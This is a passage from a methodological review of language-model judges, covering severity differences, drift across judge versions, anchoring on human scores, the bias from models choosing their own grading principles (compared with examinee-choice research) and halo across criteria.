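| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | 165 | 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | 243 | 153 |

The last column follows from the others, because the squared typical error is the squared average difference plus the squared remaining error. Sonnet 4.6 has the largest typical error of the twelve judges, but the smallest once its severity is removed. Llama 3.3 has one of the smallest average differences from people, but the largest remaining error.

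Sunkavalli also divided the variance of all the scores by source. Differences between essays on the same prompt account for 56.7 per cent, and differences in judges' severity for 16.7 per cent. Another 14.3 per cent is judge-by-essay variance, which arises when a judge scores a particular essay higher or lower than the judge's general severity would predict. Differences between repeated runs account for 7.8 per cent, and the prompts account for most of the small remainder. Subtracting a constant from each judge's scores does not reduce the judge-by-essay variance, which is nearly as large as the variance from severity.

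The judges also differed much more than the trained English raters did. On each of the four sets of English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by about 1 per cent of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15 to 33 per cent. A range over eleven judges is bound to exceed a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' were 8 to 15 times larger. This multiple depends heavily on the human benchmark. Eckes's raters were also trained, but they differed far more than this pair. If several people shared the role of "rater 1" in the English collection, averaging would also have hidden their individual severities. The audit shows that judges vary widely in severity, but not that they vary ten times as much as people in general.

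Compression was harder to establish. The judges averaged 62 points above the human scores on the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 below on the strongest fifth. Some of this difference is an artefact, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that people underrated, and almost any second rater would score those higher. To avoid this, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. Compression remained in two of the four sets, was absent in the third and was reversed in the fourth.

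Paraphrasing the rubric changed the judges' order of severity much more in English than in Portuguese. Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree, was .89 in Portuguese but .56 in English, well below the pre-registered standard of .8. In English, about one pair of judges in five changed places. A statement such as "Haiku is harsher than Nova" may therefore hold only for one wording. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found a similar sensitivity. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale, judges classified between 92.7 and 98.3 per cent of responses correctly, but a measure of their leniency fell from 81.3 to 52.4 per cent when a long, detailed prompt replaced the basic one. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) define a judge as the whole combination of model, prompt template, rubric, sampling settings, score-reading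 program and serving software, so changing any of these makes a new judge.

In a pre-registered test, Sunkavalli ranked the judges by weighted kappa with human scores, then corrected for severity and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the result was null because the largest change was .029, far below the .107 needed to rule out chance. The test couldn't have detected effects much smaller than .107, so modest effects are still possible. Severity is most clearly a problem when people use scores as absolute values or compare scores from different judges.

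### Ten models and two human raters

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, had ten models and two certified examiners score 120 short texts in Chinese, four by each of 30 American students. On overall scores from 0 to 6, Gemini 2.0 was the harshest rater, at +1.25 logits, and ChatGPT 3.5 was the most lenient model, at −0.37. The examiners were at −0.20 and −0.81, so people were again generally more lenient than models. Unlike the clock-drawing study, this one found no clear compression in the models' scores. If anything, the examiners varied their overall scores less than the Rasch model predicts.

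The two examiners differ by 0.61 logits. Without Gemini 2.0, the other nine models span only 0.87 logits, so the contrast between people and models looks much smaller than in Sunkavalli's English essays. One of the examiners also gave the models scored examples and guidance, so their agreement with that examiner is not fully independent. The published version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2026), cautions that the sample is too small to rank the models. The study does add a second language-testing setting in which judges with the same instructions differ in severity.

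### When the judge changes

Companies replace their models every few months, so a research project can easily outlast its judge. Sunkavalli's panel included five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all five. Scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 and by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. They fell by 133 from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, by 71 from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, and by 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

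If a team scores its model with Sonnet 4.5 and later with Sonnet 4.6, a real improvement of 133 points on this scale would look like no change. If it moved from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite, an unchanged model would appear to gain 125 points. Agreement with human scores changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay constant, which would have made such shifts hard to notice. But a team can't work out from a change in agreement how many points to add or subtract.

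The signs of these five shifts already show that newer judges aren't always harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested that assumption directly, with old and new versions of three open models scoring the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change:

- In a change of origin, every score moves by roughly the same amount. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations.
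- In a change of order, the new judge prefers different proposals. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals by 0.80 standard deviations and more lenient on strong ones by 0.43.
- In a loss of resolution, the judge stops telling proposals apart. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 per cent of them the same score, although it still wrote a different and specific assessment of each.

Strictly, only a change of origin is a change in severity. For Gemma, the average shift on the main set of proposals was 0.11 standard deviations, so a team that checked only averages would have concluded that little had changed. Even for Qwen, the best straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in how individual proposals' scores moved. A single severity term per judge describes the average effect of a replacement reasonably well, but it is a poor guide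 to how any one response's score will change.

Pairwise comparison avoids the change of origin because the same judge reads both responses, but it doesn't make judges interchangeable. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult comparisons from 46 to 62 per cent. No upgrade from one MiniMax release to the next made a reliable difference.

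### Anchoring on human scores

The standard remedy is to have the judge score some responses that people have already scored, called anchors, and subtract the average difference between the judge's scores and theirs from all its later scores. Sunkavalli tried this on held-out Portuguese essays. Without anchors, the judges' typical error was 191 points. Ten anchor essays reduced it to 167, thirty to 162 and a hundred to 160. With a hundred anchors, rescaling the scores as well as shifting them reduced the error to 154, though the difference from shifting alone was within the margin of error. A more flexible method, which matches the whole distribution of scores, did worse, at 178.

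Anchoring on ten essays gives most of the improvement that a simple shift in scores can give, but the remaining error is large. It comes from the judges' disagreements about particular essays and from errors in the human scores. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays and wrongly passed 1 per cent. After anchoring on a hundred essays, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent. About a quarter of its decisions were still wrong, and Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the panel is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

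Anchoring works much better for comparing averages, which is the comparison a claimed gain depends on. When Sunkavalli anchored Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on a hundred essays, the false decline of 133 points shrank to 0.1 on average. Any single correction would be within 13 points of the true value 95% of the time, so a 10-point gain across a change of judge would still be weak evidence of improvement.

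A smaller set of anchors can detect that a judge's severity has changed. If the old and new versions both score the same 20 essays, a paired test detects four of the five version changes at least 86 per cent of the time. The score differences on single essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. The fifth change, a 19-point shift in Opus, is too small to detect reliably with 20 essays and needs about 100.

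Anchors can also show whether a falling score comes from the judge or from the model under test. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had a judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-rated assistant responses while scoring new ones. A decline in the assistant can't change the scores of the fixed responses, so if those move, the judge has changed. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, scores rose on four of five criteria, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the replacement in all 60 simulated runs with 200 anchors and frequent rescoring, but in only 4 with 50 anchors and less frequent rescoring. This is compatible with Sunkavalli's result from 20 essays, because the shift was subtle and Li's test also had to allow for continuous checking. The number of anchors a project needs depends on the smallest change it needs to detect.

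Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before a new judge is used. If more than half of the scores are identical, the team shouldn't use the judge. If the ranking of responses has changed by more than it would from rescoring with the same judge, the team should rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one. Correcting for severity is enough only if neither problem occurs. Their anchors did not always give the right size of correction. GPT-5.5 was harsher than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and by 0.73 on a larger sample of proposals. Responses similar to the ones under test are therefore safer anchors.

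### Why averaging repeated runs doesn't correct a judge

Researchers often run a judge several times and average the scores. Each score reflects the judge's severity, its particular reaction to the response, and random variation between runs. Averaging reduces only the random variation, because the other two are the same in every run.

The audit's variance shares give a rough estimate of how much averaging scores helps. A single score from one judge typically differs from the panel's common view of the essay by about 98 points. Averaging three runs from that judge reduces the difference to 92, and unlimited runs would reduce it to 88. Using three different judges with one run each would reduce it to about 57, because their severities and reactions partly cancel. But the panel averaged about 88 points below the human scores, and adding more judges of the same sort would not close that gap.

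Averaging several runs does make a judge more consistent. Nine of the twelve judges met Sunkavalli's standard for consistency with a single run, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from a sampling setting that adds randomness. Yang and colleagues found the same limit to averaging in pairwise comparisons. Taking the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. Its errors on repeated votes had a correlation above 0.94, so the extra votes mostly repeated the same mistakes.

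### From essays to principles

Judges also differ in severity when they grade instructions and principles. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of whether models follow many instructions over a long conversation, had three judges grade identical responses from 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1 per cent, GPT-OSS 120B 64.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 61.2 per cent. The 6.9-point gap between the most lenient and the most severe judge was almost four times the 1.8-point difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, two successive versions of one model. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), one of five judges gave the highest average on all five criteria, a pattern consistent with general leniency.

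*BMMS* (2026) is even closer to the grading of self-chosen principles, because it checks models against their own specifications. On the same 40 test cases, GPT-4o broke a firm rule 14 times according to the main judge, 9 according to a Google model and 17 according to an OpenAI model. As in the essay audit, severity affected the level of the scores far more than the ranking of the models under test, in which at most one pair traded places.

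A judge's severity on essays does not predict its severity on principles. Gemini 2.0 was the harshest of the ten models Jiao and colleagues tested on essays, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge in *SpecEval* (2025), which tests adherence to the published specifications of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Severity also varies within essay scoring. For some of Sunkavalli's judges, it shifted by as much as 0.8 standard deviations between the two essay collections. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones had an effect of similar size.

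A judge's severity also depends on whether it sees the principles one at a time or all together. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on a rule presented alone with their verdicts on the same rule within a full set. Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, and were almost always more lenient with the full set. One of these rules, from OpenAI's specification, was about preventing imminent harm. A developer who grades an early model one principle at a time and a later one against the whole constitution could therefore report a gain even if the responses had not changed. Reasoning about each criterion separately can also bring judges' scores closer together. In *RubricEval* (2026), three judges' scores for the same responses ranged from 55 to 80 per cent when they marked a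 whole checklist at once without reasoning, and from 62 to 74 per cent when they reasoned about each item separately.

The essay audit's method can be used for principles without changes. Several judges score the same responses, and people score some of them too. Its numbers should not be carried over, including the finding that ten anchors provide most of the benefit. Li's anchors were assistant responses, but they were all scored on the same five criteria. Nobody appears to have run the full audit, with repeated scoring and human anchors, on principles that a model chose. If the model chooses a new principle for every prompt, people would have to score anchors on many different principles, and a correction that is right for "be concise" may be wrong for "admit uncertainty".

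## Criterion difficulty when the model picks its own criteria

The rating model gives each criterion a single difficulty for all responses and judges. Both versions of a model face the same difficulties if developers fix the criteria in advance, but the difficulty can change with the choice of criteria if the model being graded picks its own. Examination boards that let candidates choose their essay question have had this problem for more than a century.

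### Hard to satisfy, hard to judge, or beside the point

Some principles, such as "admit uncertainty", are hard to satisfy, so every competent judge will give many low scores on them. This is what "difficulty" refers to in the rating model.

A criterion can also be hard to judge. If the principle is "be accurate" and the traveller has four minutes to change platforms at Crewe, a judge without a station plan can't tell whether that is enough. Some judges will pass the answer and others will fail it, whatever its merits. The difficulty term describes only the average score, so this disagreement ends up in the residuals.

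Some criteria look easy only because they are irrelevant to the prompt. Almost any answer about changing trains satisfies "avoid stereotypes", for example. Suppose this principle is irrelevant to half of the prompts in a test. Every answer to those prompts passes, and the assistant passes 50 per cent of the rest. Its overall pass rate is 75 per cent, which makes the principle look 1.1 logits easier than it is on the relevant prompts. If the assistant then improves by half a logit, its pass rate rises from 50 to 62 per cent on the relevant prompts but only from 75 to 81 per cent overall, and an analyst using the overall rates would estimate a gain of 0.36 logits. A "not applicable" option solves this, provided the judge decides relevance from the prompt alone, before reading either version's answer. Without that option, a model that picks its own principles can score well by picking ones that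 are irrelevant to the prompt.

### What people and models find hard to judge

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues tested whether people and language models have trouble judging the same things. Eight people (three experts and five crowd workers) and 17 open models scored 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems from 100 news articles, from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Cong and colleagues fitted the rating model to each group's scores, then averaged the absolute residuals over the group's raters. They call this average "residual hardness". If the rating model predicts a 4 from each of three raters and they give 2, 5 and 5, the residual hardness is 1.33. If all three give a 4, it is zero.

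The two groups' estimates of summary quality correlated at .37. Their residual hardness values for the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion correlated at only .15. Cong and colleagues then counted a combination as hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
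| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

To judge consistency, a rater has to check each claim in the summary against the article. Cong and colleagues suggest that this checking is especially demanding for language models, and the number of digits and negations in a summary helped predict which cases were hard for models but easy for people. They suggest that people apply more varied standards to coherence.

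The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the larger models that researchers now often use as judges. Small size doesn't explain the mismatch within the study, though. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation for quality rose from .37 to .69, while the correlation for hardness stayed at .09. The hardness correlation is probably weak partly because of noise, since an average over three experts is a rough measure of how hard a case is. Residual hardness also mixes real disagreement with any misfit of the rating model. The opposite shifts for consistency and coherence are firmer evidence, since each rests on 1,600 summaries. The gap for consistency was still 26 points in the smaller comparison.

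Criteria that are hard to judge make a better model's lead look smaller than it is. Suppose an improved assistant deserves to win 70 per cent of its comparisons with the old one. A judge that is reliable on "be concise" will report 70 per cent, but if it has to guess in half the cases on "be accurate", it will report 60 per cent there. An assistant that switched its chosen criterion from accuracy to concision would then appear to gain ten percentage points, even if it had the same lead on both.

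### Examinations that let candidates choose

Patterson (2013), in *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items*, traces question choice to an Oxford examination of 1858. Its organisers set many more questions than candidates had to answer, to leave them "the least occasion for subsequent complaint". Choice also lets teachers concentrate on the periods or texts they know best. In the United States, an earlier version of the Advanced Placement chemistry examination asked school students to answer three of five problems. Students could choose the three problems in ten ways, and Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1991), in *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?*, point out that each combination is in effect a different test.

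Scores from different tests must be equated, or adjusted for differences in difficulty, before they can be compared. In *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, Wainer and Thissen (1994) concluded that an examination can't fairly offer a choice between questions unless the examiners can equate them. Equating them requires answers from a sample of fully motivated people who didn't choose which questions to answer. Wainer and Thissen called choice "anathema to standardized testing" unless the differences between the options are irrelevant to what the test measures. By this standard, a test of how well students build an argument might let them choose between the Corn Laws and the First World War, but a test of historical knowledge probably shouldn't. They also concluded that nobody can equate portfolios, because every student may submit a different set of work, and a model that writes a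 new principle for every prompt produces something very like a portfolio.

In *Choice Among Essay Topics*, Bridgeman, Morgan and Wang (1996) had history students say which of two topics they preferred and then write on both. Scores were about a third of a standard deviation higher on the preferred topic, but 32 per cent of the American history students and 29 per cent of the European history students scored higher on the topic they had turned down. Random choice would have produced about 50 per cent, apart from ties, so the students had some but limited knowledge of their own strengths.

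Having a choice raises scores by about a sixth of a standard deviation rather than a third, because a student with no choice would get the preferred topic about half the time. This agrees with an experiment by Powers and Bennett, described by Patterson, in which people who chose their essay prompt on a graduate admissions test scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations higher than people who were assigned the same prompt. A study of Georgia's state writing test found no benefit.

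Bridgeman and colleagues also compared the essay scores with an outside measure of each student's knowledge of history. Scores on the preferred essay correlated more strongly with that measure than scores on the other essay did (.40 against .34 in American history, and .52 against .44 in European history). Choice made the marks higher but also slightly more informative about the students, which counts against banning it.

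### Why nobody can check the correction

In a hypothetical exam, half of a class chooses a question on the First World War and averages 60, while the other half chooses one on the Corn Laws and averages 70. If each half would have matched the other's average on the question it avoided, the Corn Laws question is ten marks easier, and the examiner should correct for that. But the first half might instead have averaged only 50 on the Corn Laws, and the second half 60 on the war. Both questions would then average 60 over the whole class, so they would be equally difficult, and each half would have chosen the topic on which it is ten marks better. In that case the examiner should make no correction, even though the recorded marks are the same as in the first case.

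A compulsory section shows how able the two halves are in general, but not how either would have done on the question it avoided. Allen, Holland and Thayer (1993), in *The Optional Essay Problem and the Hypothesis of Equal Difficulty AP*, worked out what would have to be true for two optional essays to be equally difficult. Their conditions are inequalities involving quantities that nobody observes. They argue that every method of adjusting the scores has to assume something about the missing answers.

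The only way to test such an assumption is to collect those answers. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) did so with multiple-choice chemistry questions in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*. Pena, Costa and Oliveira (2018) describe the study in *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice*. The 225 students said which question in each pair they would rather answer, then answered both. In one pair, only 20 per cent preferred the much harder question. They did far better on the easy question they had rejected, and the students who preferred the easy question did better than they did on both. An examiner who saw only the chosen answers would have had to guess this. Thissen and colleagues conclude that a fair test can allow choice only when choice is unnecessary.

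The essays from the history experiment, which Allen, Holland and Thayer reanalysed in *Measuring the Benefits of Examinee-Selected Questions* (2005), support the same conclusion. According to Patterson, students who preferred a topic did better on it than other students in five of the eight samples, and in four samples they did worse on the topic they had rejected. The missing answers in an ordinary examination are therefore unlikely to resemble the ones candidates hand in.

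### Statistical models of choice

*Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice* (Bradlow and Thomas, 1998) sets out two conditions that must hold, apart from exceptional circumstances, for an ordinary rating model to work when candidates choose their questions. Given the observed answers, candidates' choices must not depend on how they would have answered the questions they left out, and they must not depend on ability. This means candidates must be unable to tell which questions they would get right, and strong candidates must not lean towards easier or harder questions than weak ones. When Bradlow and Thomas broke the first condition in simulations, the model underestimated the difficulty of all the questions, especially the optional ones.

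Later researchers have tried to model the choice itself. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Item response models for examinee-selected items*, add a personal term for choosing well:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = ability + choice effect − difficulty

Liu and Wang, in *Non-ignorable missingness item response theory models for choice effects in examinee-selected items*, fit one model to the answers and another to the pattern of choices. When they applied models of this kind to a college entrance examination, they found that more able candidates generally made better choices. Modelling the pattern of choices is practical only when there are few possible patterns. Pena and colleagues calculate that if candidates choose 20 questions out of 50, the part of the model that describes their choices needs about 94 trillion parameters.

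Pena and colleagues' own method uses data on which questions people tend to choose together. In simulations, it estimated the difficulties well when candidates favoured questions below their ability. When candidates favoured the questions they would get right, it underestimated all the difficulties by a similar amount. Two compulsory questions were enough to correct this, because they provided answers to questions that candidates had not chosen themselves, which is the kind of evidence Wainer and Thissen had asked for.

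Most of these models leave out the raters, but Liu, Qiu and Wang's *Item Response Theory Modeling for Examinee-selected Items with Rater Effect* includes them. Patterson's simulations show that candidates' choice of questions can distort the estimates for raters too. He simulated 5,000 candidates, each of whom answered either an easy or a hard question. When the abler half always took the easy question and the rest chose at random, the estimates were wrong for both the hard question and the two raters who marked it. The estimate of one rater's ability to tell good essays from bad was 40 per cent too low. The estimates for the four raters who marked other questions were mostly accurate. If each judge grades only certain principles, a model's choice of principles could similarly distort what an analyst concludes about the judges.

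### From candidates to language models

The argument that self-chosen principles have the same problem as self-chosen questions goes as follows:

1. Criteria differ in difficulty, and models differ in which criteria they do comparatively well on.
2. A model that picks its own criterion tends to pick one on which it does comparatively well.
3. The judge scores the response only on the criterion the model picked.
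4. The score therefore includes an advantage from the choice, and nobody can separate this advantage from response quality without scores on other criteria.

Few people would dispute that criteria and models differ in this way. Scoring only on the chosen principle is a design choice. Ramji and colleagues, for example, have a judge compare two answers only on the principle that the trained model invoked.

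The claim that models choose to their own advantage has the least evidence. History students chose wrongly about 30 per cent of the time, and nobody seems to have measured the equivalent rate for language models. The claim could be true even if a model doesn't know its own strengths, because training can select principles that suit it. During training, Ramji and colleagues keep a principle only if the answer revised under it comes closer to a reference answer. This favours principles that the model can already use, but it doesn't show that the model beats its rivals by more on those principles than on others, as the claim requires.

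One objection is that choosing a fitting principle may be part of the skill developers want. A traveller with four minutes to change trains needs a direct answer, and an assistant that picks "be direct" has understood something about her situation. Examination research offers some support. Thissen and Wainer (1992), in *Choosing*, found that a candidate's choice of questions alone, without the answers, could measure proficiency about as reliably as ordinary marking. Patterson quotes Wang, Wainer and Thissen as conceding that if the test consists of all the questions plus the choice, everyone has taken the same test and there is nothing to equate.

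This objection is right about what a good assistant does, but a score on the chosen principle doesn't measure it. If the assistant picks "be concise" for every prompt and always gives short answers, it will score well on concision even when a traveller needs a full list of connections. A developer who wants credit for good choices should have a judge rate how well each principle fits its prompt, before seeing any answer. This would give a separate score for choosing, which would also depend on judge severity and criterion difficulty. Patterson's example of a medical licence shows the limit of giving credit for choosing. A licensing body that needs every candidate to be able to stitch a wound and draw blood can't let candidates pick one of the two. Similarly, a developer can't show that an assistant has become better in general by using scores on whichever principle it picked.

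Researchers can avoid the examiners' problem with language models. A student who writes on the Corn Laws leaves no essay on the First World War, and a second essay would take another hour. But a judge can score a model's existing answer on every principle on the list, for a fraction of a cent each time. This means anyone can test an assumption that examiners rarely could, though it doesn't fix results from studies that scored only the chosen principle.

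A developer can grade an assistant on principles it didn't choose in two ways. The judge can score the existing answer on all of them, which shows whether the assistant followed its chosen principle at the expense of others. Or the developer can assign one of those principles, have the assistant write a new answer under it, and score that answer, which shows how well the assistant follows principles it would not have picked. An assistant that chose concision might score badly on expressing uncertainty in the first test, because a brief answer will often leave out doubts, but score well in the second, when it is assigned that principle.

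### The best of five

An illustrative calculation gives some idea of how large the advantage could be. Its inputs are assumptions rather than estimates from any study.

Two models answer the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer on one criterion. The criterion's difficulty and the judge's severity cancel because they apply equally to both answers. The first model's chance of winning therefore depends only on its lead on that criterion, measured in logits. Across all possible criteria, the leads are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits and a mean of zero, so neither model is better overall. On a typical criterion, one of the models might win 62 per cent of comparisons instead of 50. There are five criteria, with independent leads, and the first model always picks the one on which its lead is largest.

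The largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The first model's expected lead is therefore 1.16 × 0.5, or about 0.58 logits, which gives a win rate of about 64 per cent. More comparisons would shrink the margin of error around this figure but would not bring it closer to 50 per cent.

| Criteria to choose from | Expected lead, logits | Win rate |
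|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 68% |
| 50 | 1.12 | 75% |

In practice, the advantage would usually be smaller. Principles overlap, and an assistant that leads on "be direct" will probably lead on "be straightforward" too. If the leads on each pair of the five criteria correlated at 0.5, the expected lead would fall to 0.41 logits and the win rate to 60 per cent. Models may also choose badly. The history students picked their better topic about 70 per cent of the time, and a model that chose among five criteria with similar accuracy would lead by about 0.34 logits and win 58 per cent of the time. If the leads varied by only 0.2 logits instead of 0.5, even a model that always chose its best criterion would win no more than 56 per cent of the time.

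A win rate in the high fifties on self-chosen principles is therefore weak evidence of general improvement. Choice alone is less likely to explain a rate of 75 per cent, because that would require a very long list or models whose performance varies greatly across criteria. A developer can check for the effect of choice by also comparing the models on the other criteria. In the example, a model with no overall lead that is 0.58 logits ahead on its best criterion should be about 0.15 logits behind on the average of the other four, and should win only 46 per cent of comparisons there.

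### When the list changes between versions

The list of principles a model chooses for itself rarely stays the same during training. Ramji and colleagues' list, for instance, shrank by about half over four rounds. How such a change affects scores depends on which principles disappear.

If an assistant's pass rates on five principles are 73, 62, 50, 38 and 27 per cent, its average is 50 per cent. Removing the two hardest principles raises the average to 62 per cent, although the answers have not changed. Shortening the list can also lower the average. If a list has three versions of "be concise", each with a pass rate of 73 per cent, and three unrelated principles, each with a pass rate of 27 per cent, the average is again 50 per cent. Merging the three versions into one is reasonable, but it lowers the average to 38 per cent.

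In pairwise comparisons, randomly cutting the list in the example above from ten criteria to five would reduce the model's win rate from 68 to 64 per cent, because it would have fewer criteria to choose from. But if the five that remain are those on which the model has its largest leads, its average lead would be 0.37 logits, and it would win 59 per cent of comparisons even if it then picked among them at random. The favourable selection would then happen when the list is shortened rather than at each prompt, and a reader who sees only the final five criteria is unlikely to notice it.

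If each version is graded only on its own list, the rating model needs some principles that appear on both lists, for the same reason that Pena and colleagues needed compulsory questions. Developers should have fixed these principles before training, because others may remain on both lists only because they suit the model. A shared principle must also keep its meaning. If "be assertive" is merged into "be direct" in a later round, the difficulty of "be direct" may change even though its name stays the same.

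A safer method is to score both versions on every principle that appears on either list. With 60 principles and 500 answers from each version, that takes 60,000 gradings. Sunkavalli's essay audit cost about 0.4 cents a call. At that price, the comparison would cost about $250.

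## Halo across criteria

When a judge scores every answer on every principle, the developer gets many scores per answer, but they may not be separate pieces of evidence. Halo is correlation among a judge's scores on different criteria beyond what the responses themselves explain. For example, a judge that favors an answer overall may score it higher on directness, honesty and concision. Chen and colleagues define the criteria in a rubric as "mutually independent units", and a developer who reports gains on five principles is relying on something close to that independence, which halo violates.

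### Halo and true correlation

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, after studying the ratings that American army officers gave their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings correlated more strongly and more evenly than he thought the qualities themselves could. An officer who thought well of a man seemed to rate him highly on everything.

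It is hard to know how strongly the qualities themselves are correlated. In 1981 another psychologist, William Cooper, distinguished this true correlation from the correlation that raters add. An answer to the Crewe traveller that begins "Probably, if your trains use neighbouring platforms" is direct, short and open about uncertainty. Even a judge with no halo would give it high scores on all three principles.

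A judge can agree well with people on a criterion without having measured that criterion. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) had language models score second-language learners' writing overall and on several aspects. GPT-4.1's overall scores had a rank correlation of .927 with human scores for complexity, while its complexity scores had a correlation of only .848. This result would follow if the aspects vary together in learners' writing, or if the human raters' overall impressions influenced their complexity scores.

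### Measuring halo from residuals

To isolate halo, analysts try to remove the part of the correlation between criteria that the responses explain. They fit the rating model and divide each residual (the actual score minus the predicted one) by its expected standard deviation under the model, which gives a standardised residual. Then, for each judge, they correlate the standardised residuals for each pair of criteria across all responses. With five criteria, the judge's residual halo is the average of the ten pairwise correlations.

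Suppose the model predicts 3.4 for directness and 2.9 for concision on one answer, and the judge gives 4 for both. Both residuals are positive. If both are negative on the next answer, and the two keep having the same sign on later answers, something other than the model's three terms is moving the judge's scores together.

The weak point of this method is the quality term. Analysts estimate a response's quality from the same scores, so the estimate absorbs part of any general impression that raised them. A simplified calculation shows how much. Suppose that, apart from quality, difficulty and severity, half of the variance in a judge's scores comes from a general impression of the response and half from independent noise on each criterion. The true correlation between criteria is then .50. With five criteria, the analyst would find:

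| Judges in the analysis | Each judge has its own impression | All judges share one impression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −.25 | −.25 |
| 2 | .29 | −.11 |
| 13 | .48 | −.02 |

With a single judge, the quality estimate absorbs all of the judge's overall impression of a response, and the residuals for each response must add up to about zero, which makes their average correlation negative. With thirteen judges, the estimate absorbs little of any one judge's impression. But if all thirteen share an impression, it is included in the quality estimate, and the average correlation is close to zero however strong the halo is.

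The statistic can also overstate halo. If one judge detects real merit that the rest of the panel misses, it will score the response above the predictions on every criterion, and the analyst will mistake this for halo.

### Halo in the essay audit

In the audit of twelve judges, Sunkavalli asked for all five competency scores for a Portuguese essay in one call. Residual halo averaged .264, ranging from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to .49 for Nova 2 Lite. Before adjustment for quality, the scores had correlations of .48 to .79. Severity did not predict halo well. Nova 2 Lite had the highest halo, but its average score was only 23 points from the human average, the smallest difference in the panel. Sonnet 4.6, the most severe judge, had a halo of .20.

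The fit statistics also suggested that the judges were not scoring the competencies independently. The mean squares were between .11 and .78, whereas independent scores should give values near 1.

Sunkavalli had planned to compare the judges with trained human raters, who had given separate trait scores to two of the English essay sets. The raters' residual halo was between .00 and .07 on one set and .26 on the other, with a pooled value of .148. On this evidence, the judges had more halo than the trained raters, as their average was .116 higher, just above the pre-registered margin of .10.

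However, this compared judges scoring Portuguese essays on competencies with people scoring English essays on traits. The human scores for the Portuguese essays had a residual halo of .48, almost as high as the worst judge's. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, which took 7,700 more calls. Analysing the judges and raters together reversed the result.

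| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two raters, analysed with the judges | The two raters, analysed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | .07–.36 | .19 | .36 and .47 | .00–.07 |
| 8 | .27–.58 | .37 | .53 and .59 | .26 |

On both sets, at least one of the two raters had more halo than any judge. The raters' scores were the same in both analyses, but their measured halo rose steeply when the judges were added. The calculation above suggests this happened because the quality estimate absorbs half of each rater's impression when the two are analysed alone, but little of it when eleven judges are added and their opinions dominate the estimate.

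The second comparison may be unfair to people for the same reason. If the two raters saw merit in an essay and the language models missed it, the joint analysis counted that merit as human halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and concedes that there might have been no second check if the first result had favoured the judges.

Halo figures from different calibrations can't be compared. If one team reports .15 for its judge and another reports .30, the difference may come entirely from the criteria or the other judges in each analysis. To find out whether halo changed between two versions of an assistant, a developer needs to analyse both versions' scores together, with the same judges and criteria.

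### Does the rubric explain the verdict?

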